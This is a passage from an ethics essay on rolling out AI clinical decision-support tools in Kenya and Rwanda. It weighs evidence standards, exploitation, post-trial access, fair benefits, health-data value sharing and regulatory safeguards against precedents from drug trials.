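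The best objection comes from a funder in the same study, who pointed out that poverty kills these children and that there is no pill for poverty. If health officials judge each product only against what a poor clinic can currently offer, they may keep approving second-best measures and never fix the clinic. That would be a good reason to oppose an AI tool that a government bought instead of training nurses, but it is a weaker reason to withhold one provided in addition to the training, since children who are ill now cannot wait for the clinic to be fixed.

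Bhan and Green also ask how unsafe a vaccine can be and still be worth using. In Mexico, Rotarix caused one obstruction per 51,000 vaccinated infants, which researchers considered clearly acceptable. One in 10,000 was probably acceptable too, but no calculation gives a cut-off. Bhan and Green propose applying principles from public health ethics, under which the product must work in real conditions and no less harmful method should be able to achieve the same end. AI Consult might not meet the second requirement, because Penda had already greatly improved its care with a simpler rule-based program and other quality work. A clinic that has not tried such measures should probably compare the AI with them as well as with doing nothing.

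The case for accepting less evidence is more complicated, and the hypothetical clinics help show which part of it is sound. Suppose a pilot of 200 patients finds no harm from the tool. The true rate of new harm could still be as high as about 1.5%. If the tool reliably prevents 15% of errors, the overstretched clinic would gain up to 1.5 percentage points and at worst see no change. The well-staffed clinic could gain at most 0.3 points and lose as much as 1.2. So the overstretched clinic can reasonably go ahead after a small safety test, but the well-staffed clinic should require more evidence.

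But that reasoning depends on knowing that the tool prevents errors. If it might prevent none, the overstretched clinic could lose 1.5 points like anyone else, no matter how many errors it makes now. Greater need can justify accepting more uncertainty about a tool's harms, but not about whether it works.

AI decision support differs most from RotaShield in how much benefit the evidence shows. In trials, RotaShield had prevented 61% to 91% of severe rotavirus diarrhoea, so it would have had a large benefit even if it had performed much worse. Neither the Kano study nor the Kenyan trial found a clear benefit from AI advice. The evidence for tuberculosis X-ray software is much stronger, and a country without radiologists has a good argument for using it even if a richer country might consider that evidence too weak.

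A clinic network can also test a tool without making everyone wait, by giving it to a random half of its clinicians. If the network sees 1,000 patients a day, or 365,000 a year, and the tool spares 1 in 100 from harm, withholding it from everyone for a year would leave 3,650 people harmed unnecessarily. Giving it to half the clinicians would cut that to about 1,825. If the tool instead raised the rate of harm by 0.2 percentage points, a full rollout would harm an extra 730 people a year, and without a comparison group the network would probably never find out.

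The delay argument is therefore a good reason to run large trials quickly and to keep ethics committees from holding them up for months, but a poor reason to skip the trials. The WHO did advise countries to introduce rotavirus vaccines even before they could monitor side effects properly, and supporters of faster rollout could cite this as a precedent. But that advice came after trials of more than 60,000 infants for each vaccine, so the countries were accepting weak monitoring, not uncertainty about whether the vaccines worked.

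### Exploitation that benefits both sides

A tool that helps patients could still be offered on unfair terms. Philosophers usually define exploitation as taking unfair advantage of someone. It can harm the victim, as in forced labour, but it can also benefit both sides. The standard example of mutual benefit is a drowning person who agrees to pay $100,000 for a rescue. The swimmer is better off paying than drowning, but most people think the rescuer has done something wrong.

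Alan Wertheimer, an American philosopher, did much to develop this idea of mutually beneficial exploitation and applied it to clinical research. In an offshored trial, patients may freely agree to take part and get care they could not otherwise have had, while the company gets cheap, quick results. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001), he judges a transaction fair if its price matches the one people would agree on in a competitive market where neither side was under undue pressure or knew much more than the other.

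According to what philosophers call the non-worseness claim, running a programme in Rwanda on unfair terms can't be morally worse than staying away if Rwandans still benefit. The reasoning is that a company usually has no duty to run a programme there, and nobody blames the many companies that do nothing. Landstrom quotes Wertheimer's original version, in which the unfair deal "certainly can't be morally worse" than no deal. Wertheimer set out the claim without accepting it, and most theorists of exploitation doubt it too. *Exploitation, Social Justice*, a blog post on his work, raises the related question of why researchers should owe more to people they have already helped than to needier people they have not helped.

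The claim holds only under strict conditions. Both sides must benefit, both must consent, nobody else may be harmed, and the stronger side must be free to walk away. AI deployments often fail one or more of them:

- **Benefit.** Nobody has shown that patients are better off with the tools, except perhaps in tuberculosis screening.
- **Consent.** Many patients do not know that an AI has read their notes.
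- **Harm to others.** A tool that encouraged unnecessary antibiotics would spread resistance to people who never visited the clinic.

A sponsor that cites the non-worseness claim would therefore first have to run the studies and tell the patients. Even if it did so and the tool worked, critics of exploitation would have several replies.

#### Double standards

Macklin, in *Double standards in medical research in developing countries*, concludes that it is unacceptable to hold research in poorer countries to lower ethical standards than research in richer ones. On her view, a participant's care should not depend on where the sponsor recruited them. Landes (2005), in *Can context justify an ethical double standard for clinical research*, goes further and calls the appeal to local "context" a loophole, because it takes scarcity for granted and ignores the political and economic structures behind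 it. London, in *Equipoise and International Human-Subjects Research*, similarly warns that some ways of taking local conditions into account let researchers exploit people's deprivation.

Smith (2016) points out that Macklin retreats from her rule in some cases, such as when equal treatment would mean building a cardiac intensive care unit in the host country. Smith thinks the key question is whether the research responds to local needs, which differ between rich and poor countries. *The Ethics of Research in Lower Income Countries* argues that critics have rarely explained what makes something a double standard.

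That complaint seems fair, and the distinction between verdicts and evidence answers part of it. Approving RotaShield in Ghana and rejecting it in the US would apply one standard to two situations, but requiring a trial in Boston and not in Kigali, when doctors know equally little about the tool in both cities, looks much more like a double standard. Macklin's exception does not excuse skipping the Kigali trial. A sponsor cannot reasonably supply every Rwandan health post with a doctor or an intensive care unit, but one with $50 million can afford to test whether its product works.

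#### Background injustice

*Better to Exploit than to Neglect?* argues that a deal to offshore research can be worse than no deal, even if it benefits everyone, because a company becomes complicit in unjust conditions by profiting from them but not by staying away.

Other philosophers doubt that background injustice is what makes a deal exploitative. Matt Zwolinski imagines a builder who charges the normal price to rebuild a house that an arsonist burned down. The builder profits from a crime, but few people would call that exploitation. Zwolinski also thinks it would be exploitative to demand a traveller's entire wealth for a rescue from the desert, even if the traveller got stranded through poor planning. In both cases, the terms of the deal seem to matter more than how the person came to need help.

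Applied to AI, Zwolinski's examples suggest that a company does nothing wrong simply by selling a useful tool to a country that is short of nurses. The complicity argument is stronger against a sponsor that works to preserve conditions it benefits from, for instance by lobbying against device rules that would require it to run trials.

#### The division of gains

A third reply is that the stronger side takes too much, but it is hard to measure how much is too much. If a thirsty traveller pays $1,000 for a bottle of water that saves their life, the traveller gains far more than the seller, yet the seller seems to be exploiting the traveller. An AI company could likewise point out, correctly, that a child whose pneumonia its tool catches gains more than the company ever will from that child's record, but this would not show that the terms were fair.

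Wertheimer's market test works better here. It compares the deal with what Rwanda would have obtained if several suppliers had competed for its clinics and it had known what its health data were worth. Rwanda's talks with Anthropic about a data platform suggest the country may have some choice of supplier. But because OpenAI's announcement contains no terms on the data, outsiders cannot apply the test.

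*Sweatshops, Exploitation, and the Nonworseness Claim* (2022) argues that factory owners must pay a fair wage even though they had no obligation to hire anyone. By the same reasoning, a sponsor that was free to stay out of Rwanda would still owe fair terms once it went in. This seems right, because the non-worseness claim compares an unfair deal only with no deal. A sponsor that can afford a fair deal has a third option, and it is reasonable to blame the sponsor for not taking it.

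### Should anyone step in?

Wertheimer separates whether a deal is wrong from whether outsiders should stop it. His "permitted exploitation principle" holds that outsiders should not stop a deal if the weaker side benefits and makes an informed, voluntary choice, and nobody else suffers. *Against Permitted Exploitation in Developing World Research Agreements* (Wenner, 2014) challenges this principle using the case of Surfaxin, a drug for newborns with breathing failure.

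Discovery Labs planned to test Surfaxin against a placebo in Latin America, although doctors in rich countries already had effective treatments. The drug would have been too expensive to sell widely in the host countries. After a public outcry, the company compared it with an existing treatment instead and moved the trial to richer countries. The Latin American hospitals lost the equipment and training they had been promised, and none of their babies received the drug. Supporters of Wertheimer's principle can fairly say that the protest deprived those hospitals of real benefits.

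Wenner concludes instead that rules have to cover every country at once. Poor communities compete to host research, so one that asks for better terms loses the trial to another. She compares such rules to a minimum wage, which protects workers who would otherwise undercut each other. The rules wouldn't necessarily drive research out of poorer countries, because it is so much cheaper there. One estimate put the cost of developing a tuberculosis treatment at $26.6 million in a rich country and $9.9 million in a developing one, so sponsors could pay more and still save money. She thinks US and EU regulators could enforce the rules by refusing to approve drugs tested on unfair terms.

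That threat would be weaker for AI in the US, because the law there probably exempts tools like AI Consult, leaving their makers no approval to lose. African countries would have to agree on common conditions, or the EU would have to act alone. Wenner also concedes that her argument applies less well to charities, whose budgets are limited. If fairer terms cost the Gates Foundation more per clinic, it might reach fewer clinics. But she expects charities to exploit people less often, because they usually work on local health problems.

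### Who can agree on a country's behalf?

Ethicists who favour letting host communities negotiate their own benefits argue that outsiders should not decide whether a deal is worth the risk. On this view, foreign critics are being paternalistic if they object to tools that Rwanda wants. But "Rwanda" could mean the health ministry, the nurses or the patients, and each can agree to different things.

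A ministry is the right body to weigh risks across a whole population. If a tool would help 15 patients and harm five, an elected government has a better claim to decide whether to use it than a foreign ethicist or company. But ministers may also want the sponsor's money, they do not bear the risk themselves, and they cannot consent for individual patients.

Clinicians know whether the advice arrives in time to use and whether the pharmacy stocks the medicine. They are also legally responsible when a suggestion is wrong, which gives them a strong claim to a say in whether the software is used. However, a nurse whose employer has adopted it may find it hard to refuse, so a ministry should not treat nurses' use of a tool as proof that they agreed to it.

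Communities are harder to consult because nobody speaks for all of them. Wenner uses the term loosely, for the choices of individual members together with some local process for making joint decisions. A district meeting could discuss whether a company may train models on anonymised records, since this affects everyone and no single patient can settle it. But the meeting couldn't agree to treatment on behalf of somebody who objected. The polio vaccine boycott in Kano shows that official support for a programme may not be enough if residents do not trust it.

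None of these groups can make an informed choice without knowing roughly how often the tool helps and how often it harms in clinics like theirs. In 2000, ministers hesitated over a vaccine with strong trial results because nobody had tested it on children like those in their countries. Rwanda's government welcomed Horizon 1000 without any results from patients at rural health posts like its own.

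The two decisions are not quite comparable, because a clinic can stop using software but cannot take back a vaccine, and a pilot is one way to get the missing data. Rwanda's choice is easy to defend if the pilots measure errors and compare clinics with and without the tool. If they only track installations, the ministry will know little more when it decides on a national rollout than it did when it signed.

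## What should patients, clinics and countries get in return?

A participant who improves on a new drug may lose it when the trial ends, and the drug may never go on sale in the country that hosted the trial. Research ethics has separate rules for these problems, one on post-trial access for participants and one on availability for the rest of the host community. Both rules come from drug research and fit AI tools poorly, because a clinic usually rents the software instead of owning it, and its patients' records may be valuable to the supplier.

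### What sponsors owe participants

In 2000 the World Medical Association added post-trial access to the Declaration of Helsinki, assuring every participant of the best treatment the study had identified, according to *Vulnerability, social value and the equitable sharing of benefits from research*. Sponsors objected that they could not supply a drug straight after a trial, because regulators need time to approve it. The association also considered access the state's duty, not the individual researcher's. A 2004 note asked researchers only to describe their access arrangements in the study plan for an ethics committee to consider. Latin American countries rejected the weakened Declaration. In 2012 Brazil required sponsors to supply the drug free for as long as it helped the participant, according to *The High "Cost" of Experimental Drugs Obtained Through Health Litigation in Brazil*.

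The 2024 Declaration of Helsinki is stricter than the 2013 version, which asked sponsors, researchers and host governments to provide for participants who still needed the treatment after a trial (quoted in World Medical Association, 2024). Sponsors and researchers must now arrange this before the trial starts, for every participant who still needs a treatment that the trial finds beneficial and reasonably safe. They must tell participants about the arrangements when asking for consent, and only an ethics committee can approve an exception.

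The World Medical Association allows sponsors, researchers, health systems or governments to provide the treatment, so a sponsor can comply by arranging for a ministry to pay. A poor country's ministry may not be able to pay as promised. The CIOMS guidelines partly address this by placing the obligation on the researcher and sponsor, who must show the ethics committee that anyone else involved has agreed to the plan.

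CIOMS also helps committees decide how much a sponsor owes. The duty is stronger if stopping the treatment would take away someone's ability to speak or live independently, or if the local health system has nothing as good. It is weaker for a minor or passing condition, and a sponsor may be unable to meet it in full if very many people qualify. Access may end once the public health system offers the treatment, or after a period that the sponsor, researchers and community agreed on before the trial.

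Drug companies accept much of this in principle. Kelman, Kang and Crawford (2019), in *Continued Access to Investigational Medicinal Products for Clinical Trial Participants*, describe Roche's 2013 policy on when continued access is appropriate. They accept that continued access is sometimes an ethical obligation and that it matters most in poorer countries. They also stress that it involves many parties and a lot of logistics.

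### How often drug sponsors meet the duty

Many trials have no plan for access to the treatment after the trial ends. Seralegne, Wangamati and colleagues (2025), in *Post-trial access practices in conducted clinical trials*, contacted 300 people who had run or sponsored trials of treatments for malaria, tuberculosis and neglected tropical diseases in sub-Saharan Africa. Of the 37 who completed the survey, 16 reported no discussions or arrangements about access, nine had made plans, and 12 had carried them out. People who had made arrangements were probably more likely to respond, so the true share of trials without them may be higher.

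*Who should pay for the continuity of post-trial health care treatments?* reports an analysis of trials in the EU's register. Of those in high-income countries, 54% had no plan for post-trial access, compared with 38% in low- and middle-income countries. One likely reason is that sponsors expect patients in rich countries to get further care from their own health systems. The figures don't show how many of the plans were carried out.

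Availability in the host country is easier to check, because regulators publish their approvals. *Evaluation of Drug Trials in High-, Middle-, and Low-Income Countries* (Miller, Mello and colleagues, 2021) followed 34 new drugs that the US approved in 2012 and 2014, all from large companies. Five years after US approval, regulators had approved only five of them in every country that had helped to test them. Of 70 host countries outside the US, 22 had access to the drugs they had helped to test, and access was lowest in Africa.

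This is a demanding measure. The typical drug was tested in 25 countries besides the US, and it failed if even one approval was missing. This may also explain the odd result that lower-middle-income countries did better than upper-middle-income ones (22% of countries against 9%). The lower-middle-income countries had hosted trials of far fewer drugs, so they needed fewer approvals for a perfect record. But the study overstates access in one respect, because approval does not mean that patients can afford a drug.

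As Miller and colleagues rightly argue, a company that never applies for approval in a host country takes the decision away from that country's regulator. It may not apply simply because the market is small. Makers of LLM tools, by contrast, often need no approval and can sell access to a model in most countries over the internet. If availability meant only being on sale, AI companies would probably have a better record than drug companies.

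### Reasonable availability or fair benefits?

Reasonable availability is the requirement that a product tested in a community be made available there afterwards. CIOMS introduced it in 1993. The current version requires sponsors and researchers to make every effort to provide a successful product as soon as possible, and CIOMS adds that the community won't benefit unless the price is reasonable. The idea is attractive because it addresses the worst feature of the Kano trial, in which Pfizer tested on Nigerian children a drug it expected to sell mainly to Americans.

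The main objection to requiring sponsors to make successful products available is that most trials do not produce one. Wendler and Shah (2017), in *Fair Benefits and Its Critics*, point out that early safety trials, observational studies and trials of drugs that fail all put people at risk and leave nothing to make available. A sponsor could meet the requirement in all of these studies while the host community got nothing.

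Fair benefits is the rival view that a host community may be repaid in other ways, such as staff, clinics or revenue, if the whole package is fair. It grew out of a talk the ethicist Reidar Lie gave at a 2001 workshop in Malawi. In *The Fair Benefits Approach Revisited*, Lie stands by the original point that committees should not require guaranteed availability as a condition of approving research, because research can meet a country's health needs without leading to a product.

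The framework has three conditions besides the requirement that the research respond to local health needs:

- The benefits should rise with the risks that participants and communities accept, and with how much other people gain from the research.
- People in the host country should help to decide what the benefits are.
- The terms should be public. Supporters propose a record of earlier deals, perhaps kept by the World Health Organization, which negotiators could use much as lawyers use past cases.

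The best argument against fair benefits is that communities may have too little bargaining power to get good terms. Wendler and Shah discuss a criticism by Alex London and Kevin Zollman, who expect communities to undercut each other until the benefits are small. Wenner wants something like a minimum wage for research for the same reason. Miller and colleagues doubt that local committees in poor countries can regularly negotiate good terms with large multinational companies. Wendler and Shah reply that the framework needs refining and that no rival is clearly better. They are right that reasonable availability does not solve the bargaining problem either, since somebody still has to negotiate the price.

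Other critics object that the fair benefits approach ignores the past injustice that made the host country poor. Wendler and Shah answer that correcting that injustice one trial at a time would be odd and inefficient. Their answer seems right for a single clinic study but less convincing for a programme that covers 1,000 clinics in four countries, because a sponsor on that scale can affect how a health system develops.

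The two views give different answers for an AI tool. Suppose a sponsor brings electricity, an internet connection and an AI assistant to a rural clinic, and a trial finds that the assistant does not help patients. Under reasonable availability, the sponsor owes the community nothing more, because there is no successful product. Under fair benefits, the electricity and the connection could be the community's return, and the clinic could still use them to order medicines or call a doctor. Since nobody has yet shown that LLM advice makes patients healthier, a clinic would be unwise to accept the tool as its only return.

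Requiring both also makes sense. CIOMS already expects sponsors to make successful products available, help build local research capacity and, in some cases, add other benefits such as investment in clinics. The public record of deals would be harder to create for AI, because sponsors would have to publish their terms first.

### What does access to software mean?

Most patients do not need an AI tool after their visit. If the software detects a child's pneumonia, the child needs antibiotics for a few days and has usually recovered by the end of the trial. Patients with long-term conditions such as high blood pressure have more to lose, because the tool might check their treatment at every visit. The clinic and its staff depend on the software most directly, but rules that protect "participants" barely cover them.

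Agweyu and colleagues warn that clinicians who rely on automated reasoning for a long time could lose skills, and they cite an observational study that raised the same concern about doctors who perform colonoscopies. If a clinical officer has stopped checking doses because the software does it, withdrawing the software could put patients at more risk than if the clinic had never had it.

Definitions of continued access do not help much. The *Ethics Committees Post Trial Continued Access Resource* (2025), from the MRCT Center in Boston, defines it as the provision of a medicine or the "continued maintenance" of a significant-risk device. Software needs maintenance too, because somebody has to keep it running, fix faults and update its guidelines. But AI Consult would probably not count as a significant-risk device, because Kenya's regulator decided that the tool was outside its remit.

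The duty also begins only if a trial finds a benefit, and the Kenyan trial found no significant effect on treatment failure. The sponsors therefore owed nobody post-trial access to AI Consult under either the Declaration or CIOMS. This is reasonable when a product does not work, but the trial was too small to show whether AI Consult works. A sponsor who runs small trials may never find a significant benefit, and so may never owe anything. An ethics committee could address this by asking, before a trial starts, what the clinics will receive if the result is uncertain.

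AI Consult shows how little of such a tool a clinic may control:

| Part | Who controls it | What another clinic can get |
|---|---|---|
| Record system and its link to the model | EasyClinic and Penda Health | A demonstration copy, or a commercial licence by negotiation |
| Instructions that Penda wrote for the model | Penda Health | The full text, free of charge |
| GPT-4o, the model | OpenAI | Paid access on OpenAI's terms, but not a copy |

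Penda and EasyClinic offer the demonstration copy for up to three years after the trial report's publication. It costs $700 to set up and up to $500 a month to host, so a health ministry could test it for three years for at most $18,700. Applicants need only describe their plans in a page and sign a suitable agreement. This is more than many drug companies offer, and it lets a ministry examine the software before buying it. But the copy is only a test environment, and a ministry would have to negotiate the price of using the full system on patients.

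Publishing the instructions is useful because other developers can read what Penda told the model about Kenyan diseases and guidelines and reuse it in a different record system. But the instructions alone do not reproduce the tool, because a different model may respond differently to the same text.

Penda built the tool before the trial began, so its access depends on OpenAI rather than on the trial's sponsor. In a report accepted in June 2026, Agweyu and colleagues wrote that anyone could buy access to GPT-4o under OpenAI's conditions. OpenAI had removed the model from ChatGPT four months earlier, though it was still selling it to developers at that point. A clinic can use up its stock of a drug after the maker stops production, but a clinic that rents a model loses the service the day the owner switches it off.

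A forced change of model can harm patients if short notice makes a clinic switch before anyone has checked how the new model handles local cases, even though the replacement is likely to be more capable. A clinic could reasonably ask its supplier for enough notice to run a silent test of the new model on its own notes first. If the developer has published the model's files for download, the clinic could keep the old version as long as it liked, but it would need its own computers and people to run it.

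### When the free credits end

Penda had already chosen the model when OpenAI gave it free computing credits, so the credits were not the reason for its choice. Such credits can still make it harder for a clinic to change suppliers, because it builds its instructions, training and habits around one supplier while the service is free.

The model's price is a fairly small concern because it came to 4 cents per patient in the trial. Even if OpenAI charged ten times as much, the model would cost 40 cents per patient, compared with the average of $3.71 spent on antibiotics in the AI group. Horizon 1000's average budget of $50,000 per clinic would cover the model's use in 1.25 million consultations at 4 cents each, enough for 68 years at 50 patients a day.

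Donor money is therefore needed mostly for electricity, an internet connection, devices, repairs, the record system and the engineers who keep it working. Agweyu and colleagues caution that the savings on antibiotics do not show that the tool saves money once all the costs of owning it are counted. Five years of free AI would be of little use to a rural clinic that could not pay for its internet connection in the third year.

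CIOMS's idea of a fixed period that everyone agrees in advance would suit these programmes. A sponsor could promise to cover the running costs for, say, five years, and the ministry could agree before the start what it would take over afterwards. Clinics that join Horizon 1000 in 2028, the programme's last planned year, have the most reason to ask who will cover those costs in 2030.

### Babylon in Rwanda

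Rwanda has already lost a digital health provider. The British company Babylon launched its Rwandan service, Babyl, in 2016. People called or texted, and nurses and doctors advised them by phone, so AI played a much smaller part than in the tools sponsors are introducing now. In 2020 the government signed a ten-year agreement with Babylon to extend the service to everyone aged 12 or over, and more than two million people registered.

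Babylon ran out of money and collapsed in 2023, and its Rwandan service closed with most of its ten-year term remaining. The company's main financial troubles were in its much larger business outside Rwanda, so Rwanda could have lost the service even if it had been a perfect customer.

A plan for somebody else to take over Babyl might have helped, with copies of the patients' records in a usable format, a licence for the software and local staff who knew how to run it. Post-trial rules would not have helped, because Babyl was an ordinary service rather than a trial. Nor would a longer contract, because a company without money cannot honour it.

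OpenAI and the Gates Foundation are much stronger partners than Babylon was, so a sudden collapse is less likely. But a large company can end a small programme without going bankrupt, and a foundation can change its priorities, so the clinic could still lose the service. Rwanda's government may be better prepared for a supplier to leave than it was in 2020. Its National Health Intelligence Center now brings health data together under the ministry, so a departing supplier would be less likely to take the only copy of the data.

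### What patient data did the Kenyan tool send?

According to Agweyu and colleagues, AI Consult sent OpenAI's model all the structured data and free text the clinician had entered, after removing names, contact details and national identification numbers. They state that they handled all the data in line with Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019.

Removing names from clinical notes protects most people but does not always make the notes anonymous. The free text might mention a rare disease, an age and a workplace, which together could identify the patient. The Declaration therefore also covers "re-identifiable" data, and requires researchers to get consent for any later use they can foresee.

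OpenAI's stated policy is not to train its models on data that business customers send it, unless they agree. If that applied to Penda, the notes helped OpenAI much less than critics of data extraction might assume. The company still benefited, because it could show that a health provider had used its model on thousands of real patients. It also learned how clinicians respond to alerts by working on the tool and the earlier study.

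The comparison-group patients in that earlier study got the worst deal, because the tool ran in shadow mode and they supplied data but could not benefit from it. In the later trial, Penda switched the tool off for the comparison group.

Within 12 months of the report, the trial team also plans to publish the clinicians' notes, the model's replies, the patients' outcomes and the experts' scores for the 2,000 closely reviewed cases in a public repository, without identifiers. Until then, researchers can apply for the data, and both PATH and the Kenyan ethics committee will review their requests. Kenyan scientists could benefit by using the data to test cheaper or locally run models. But once the files are public, companies can train on them too, and nobody in Kenya can ask those companies for anything in return.

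### Does European law push data collection to poorer countries?

Van Kolfschooten and colleagues argue that strict EU rules may lead companies to collect health data in poorer countries. Developers of medical AI need many health records, which are hard to get in Europe. Hospitals keep them in incompatible formats and are reluctant to share them cheaply. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Europe's main privacy law, prohibits the use of health data, with limited exceptions. The AI Act increases demand for data by requiring developers of high-risk systems to train them on data that is representative and free of errors.

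According to this argument, none of these laws closely regulates how a company obtains records abroad. The AI Act sets standards for a dataset's quality but not for patients' consent. The Medical Device Regulation applies the Declaration of Helsinki to clinical investigations, but not to records from an app or a hospital partnership. A company could therefore collect data in a country with weak enforcement, train its product there and sell it in Europe.

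The GDPR applies to data processing in the context of a company's European establishment, wherever the patients live, so a Dutch company that trained a model on Kenyan records would normally have to comply. Van Kolfschooten and colleagues therefore overstate the gap in protection when they write that the law does not cover people outside the EU unless a company specifically targets them. The gap is wider when a company based elsewhere gathers and processes the records outside Europe and sells only the finished product in Europe.

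The argument also goes further than the evidence. Van Kolfschooten and colleagues cite research on large-scale collection of personal data in Africa and describe projects such as the free Wi-Fi that Google launched in Lagos in 2018 and Facebook's Free Basics, which gave people in more than 20 African countries free access to selected websites. They acknowledge that such infrastructure may not result directly from EU law, and that the full extent of the practice in health AI is hard to trace because companies keep their data agreements and development methods secret. They do not identify a medical AI product that a company trained on African records to avoid European rules.

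Secrecy explains part of this gap, so the lack of a documented case is not strong evidence that it never happens. But EU law is a poor explanation for the deployments in Kenya and Rwanda, because OpenAI is an American company and the clinics use the tools on their own patients.

Van Kolfschooten and colleagues object that companies export tools that work less well in Africa, citing a breast cancer detection tool as an example. They also object to companies taking African data, even though developers would need that data to make the tools work better. These objections are compatible if the problem is the terms on which companies collect the data, rather than the collection itself. Rwanda wants models that learn from its own records, but it can still refuse to let a supplier use those records in products for other markets without paying.

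### Sharing the value of the data

Van Kolfschooten and colleagues suggest several models, including the Nagoya Protocol, an international agreement that requires anyone using a country's plants, animals or microbes for research to first get consent and agree to share the benefits. A health ministry could similarly require a company to agree on payment, training or free use of the product before using the country's records.

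This works best for products with a traceable source, such as a medicine that comes from one plant. An LLM learns from an enormous amount of text, so it would be very hard to say how much of its value came from Kenyan notes. A fixed payment at the start would avoid that calculation, as would a right to use the finished tool at a low price. But van Kolfschooten and colleagues warn that access to an algorithm is of little use where clinics lack the equipment to run it.

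Another approach is tiered consent, which the African Academy of Sciences has recommended. Participants choose from a list of uses instead of accepting or refusing everything. A patient in Nairobi might let the clinic use their notes to check its own work and let Kenyan universities study them, but refuse to let a foreign company train a commercial product on them. The Kenyan trial obtained written consent before each consultation, so adding a few boxes to the form would have been feasible. It would be harder in routine care, where nurses have little time and few patients will have thought about AI training.

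A single patient cannot bargain with a company, because one patient's record is worth almost nothing to it, though the records of a whole country may be worth a lot. Tiered consent protects people who object, but a ministry or a community body has to negotiate the return for everyone else.

The EU could also use its own programmes. Its new European Health Data Space, a system for sharing health records within the EU, does not explicitly provide for sharing benefits with other countries. Van Kolfschooten and colleagues propose that the European Commission use the rules it will write for the system to encourage fair agreements with those countries. They also suggest requiring EU-funded projects that use data from poorer countries to involve local researchers and give them fair access to the results. This would be fairly easy to enforce because the EU controls the money, but it would not cover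 private companies that pay for their own research.

### Kenya's health agreement with the United States

Some people may distrust an agreement that their government negotiates for them. In December 2025 Kenya and the United States signed a five-year health agreement worth about $2.5 billion, of which the US was to provide up to $1.6 billion. The money was mainly for programmes against diseases such as HIV and malaria, not for AI. The agreement also provided for sharing health data with the US, and the Consumer Federation of Kenya, a campaign group, went to court to stop it.

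Within days, the High Court suspended the agreement's provisions for transferring health data until it could hear the case. The government replied that it would share only data that did not identify individuals and that Kenyan law would continue to protect the records. Those protections would address much of the privacy concern, but not what Kenya should receive for data that may be valuable even without names.

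The dispute also shows how hard it is for a ministry to bargain when it needs the other side's money for medicines. Kenya could refuse an AI company and lose a tool of uncertain benefit, but it could not easily refuse a donor that helped to pay for HIV treatment. Governments that want a good price for their data would do better to negotiate separately from aid and publish the terms before signing, so that patients' groups can object without putting anyone's treatment at risk.

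## Which safeguards could travel with the tool?

A customs officer can stop a shipment of an unlicensed drug, but a clinic can connect to an AI model without importing anything. Where the local regulator has little power over software, patients depend on checks by others, such as a foreign regulator, a funder or an independent safety board. Lawmakers and research funders created several such checks in response to abuses in drug trials. Most of them work only if the sponsor needs something the checker can withhold.

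### Conditions for selling in Europe

In 2001 the EU adopted a directive on good clinical practice, the international standard for running drug trials ethically and keeping reliable records. In 2004 it extended the directive's ethical requirements to trials abroad through Regulation 726/2004, the law that governs the European Medicines Agency (EMA). A company that asks EMA to approve a drug must state that any trials it ran outside the EU met those requirements. In 2012 EMA told its assessors to check this for every trial in an application, including how researchers obtained consent and whether a placebo was acceptable.

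Van Kolfschooten and colleagues cite EMA figures showing that 27.8% of the trials behind applications from 2005 to 2011 took place outside Europe and North America. The main trials among these enrolled 23,165 patients at 1,024 sites in Africa, an average of 23 per site. Inspectors could therefore have visited only a fraction of the sites, and EMA must have relied largely on sponsors' paperwork. Such paperwork can be unreliable, as the backdated ethics letter that Pfizer sent the US regulator shows.

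Van Kolfschooten and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that the rule gave these patients extra protection, but acknowledge that there is hardly any data on its effect. The Seroquel case is one reason for doubt, because AstraZeneca ran the placebo trials almost exclusively in poorer countries, yet the researchers date the drug's approval to 2007, three years after the EU adopted the rule. The case may not be a fair test, because some drugs reach European patients through national regulators instead of EMA.

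The EU published a replacement for the 2004 law on 3 December 2026, and most of it will apply from December 2028, according to *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026) by EPTRI, a European network for research on children's medicines. A draft from earlier in 2026 kept the sponsor's declaration about trials abroad.

Neither version protects patients whose clinic uses AI Consult, because nobody needs European approval to use the tool in Nairobi. OpenAI sells the underlying model in Europe, but as a general-purpose product that needs no clinical trial. The EU's AI Act covers foreign companies only if people use the system's output within the EU.

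Import conditions work best when a sponsor tests a product on poor patients to sell it to rich ones, as Pfizer did in Kano. They would have done nothing for the unscreened women in India, because the researchers had no product to sell in Europe. Van Kolfschooten and colleagues propose a similar condition for AI, under which Europe would approve a system only if its developer had collected the data ethically everywhere. That could help patients whose X-rays a company uses to develop software for German hospitals, but it would not affect a programme like Horizon 1000.

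### Assessment by a stronger regulator

EMA's *Medicines for use outside the European Union* describes EU-M4all, a procedure the agency has used since 2004 to assess some medicines that companies intend to sell outside the EU. Its assessors apply the same scientific standards as for European medicines, but they weigh the benefits and risks for the people who would take the product. Experts from the World Health Organization (WHO) and from regulators in the target countries take part. A procedure like this could have given African ministers an assessment of RotaShield based on African death rates instead of American ones.

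After EMA gives its opinion, the company still has to register the product in each country, but it can use the opinion to speed up WHO prequalification, a check that a product meets international standards of quality, safety and effectiveness. United Nations agencies and other large donors use the list of prequalified products when deciding what to buy. A manufacturer that fails the check can therefore lose sales even in a country whose regulator would have missed the problem.

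Between 2004 and 2020 EMA issued only 12 positive opinions, fewer than one a year, but they led to 142 authorisations in 91 countries. Cost may be one reason there were so few, since EMA charges the same fees as for a European application and waives them only in exceptional cases. A company with a product for poor patients may not think the fees are worth paying.

The procedure can be fast. EMA assessed lenacapavir, an injection that prevents HIV infection, in 120 days instead of the usual 210, with regulators from Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and several other countries taking part. EMA's *Understanding EU M4All* (2025) attributes the speed to strong trial results, good safety data, the company's quick answers and the agency's earlier experience with the drug as an HIV treatment. An LLM tool for nurses could not yet offer comparable trial results.

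EMA's EU-M4all procedure covers only medicines and vaccines, so it could not apply to AI tools. Independent bodies assess most medical devices in Europe, so EMA has little experience of judging clinical software. WHO could still adapt the idea behind prequalification by publishing a list of AI tools that had passed independent tests. The Global Fund and the Gates Foundation could then agree to pay only for tools on the list. The list would have to name the exact version of the model, because a supplier can replace the model without changing the product's name.

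### What reliance can cover

The EMA publishes its assessment reports partly so that other regulators can rely on them. Countries can register a product through a joint WHO procedure or on their own. Kenya can reasonably rely on a European assessment of lenacapavir because the drug works in much the same way in both places.

The effect of decision support depends on the nurse, the language, the record system and what the pharmacy has in stock. In Kano, a model's advice barely improved health workers' plans, even though such models do very well on written cases. A Rwandan regulator could therefore learn little from a European certificate about whether the tool helps Rwandan patients.

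Some checks would still be worth sharing. One agency could measure how often a model invents a drug dose or misreads a laboratory value, and check whether the supplier stores the notes securely and how much notice it gives before withdrawing a version. Other countries could use those results and concentrate on testing the tool with local health workers.

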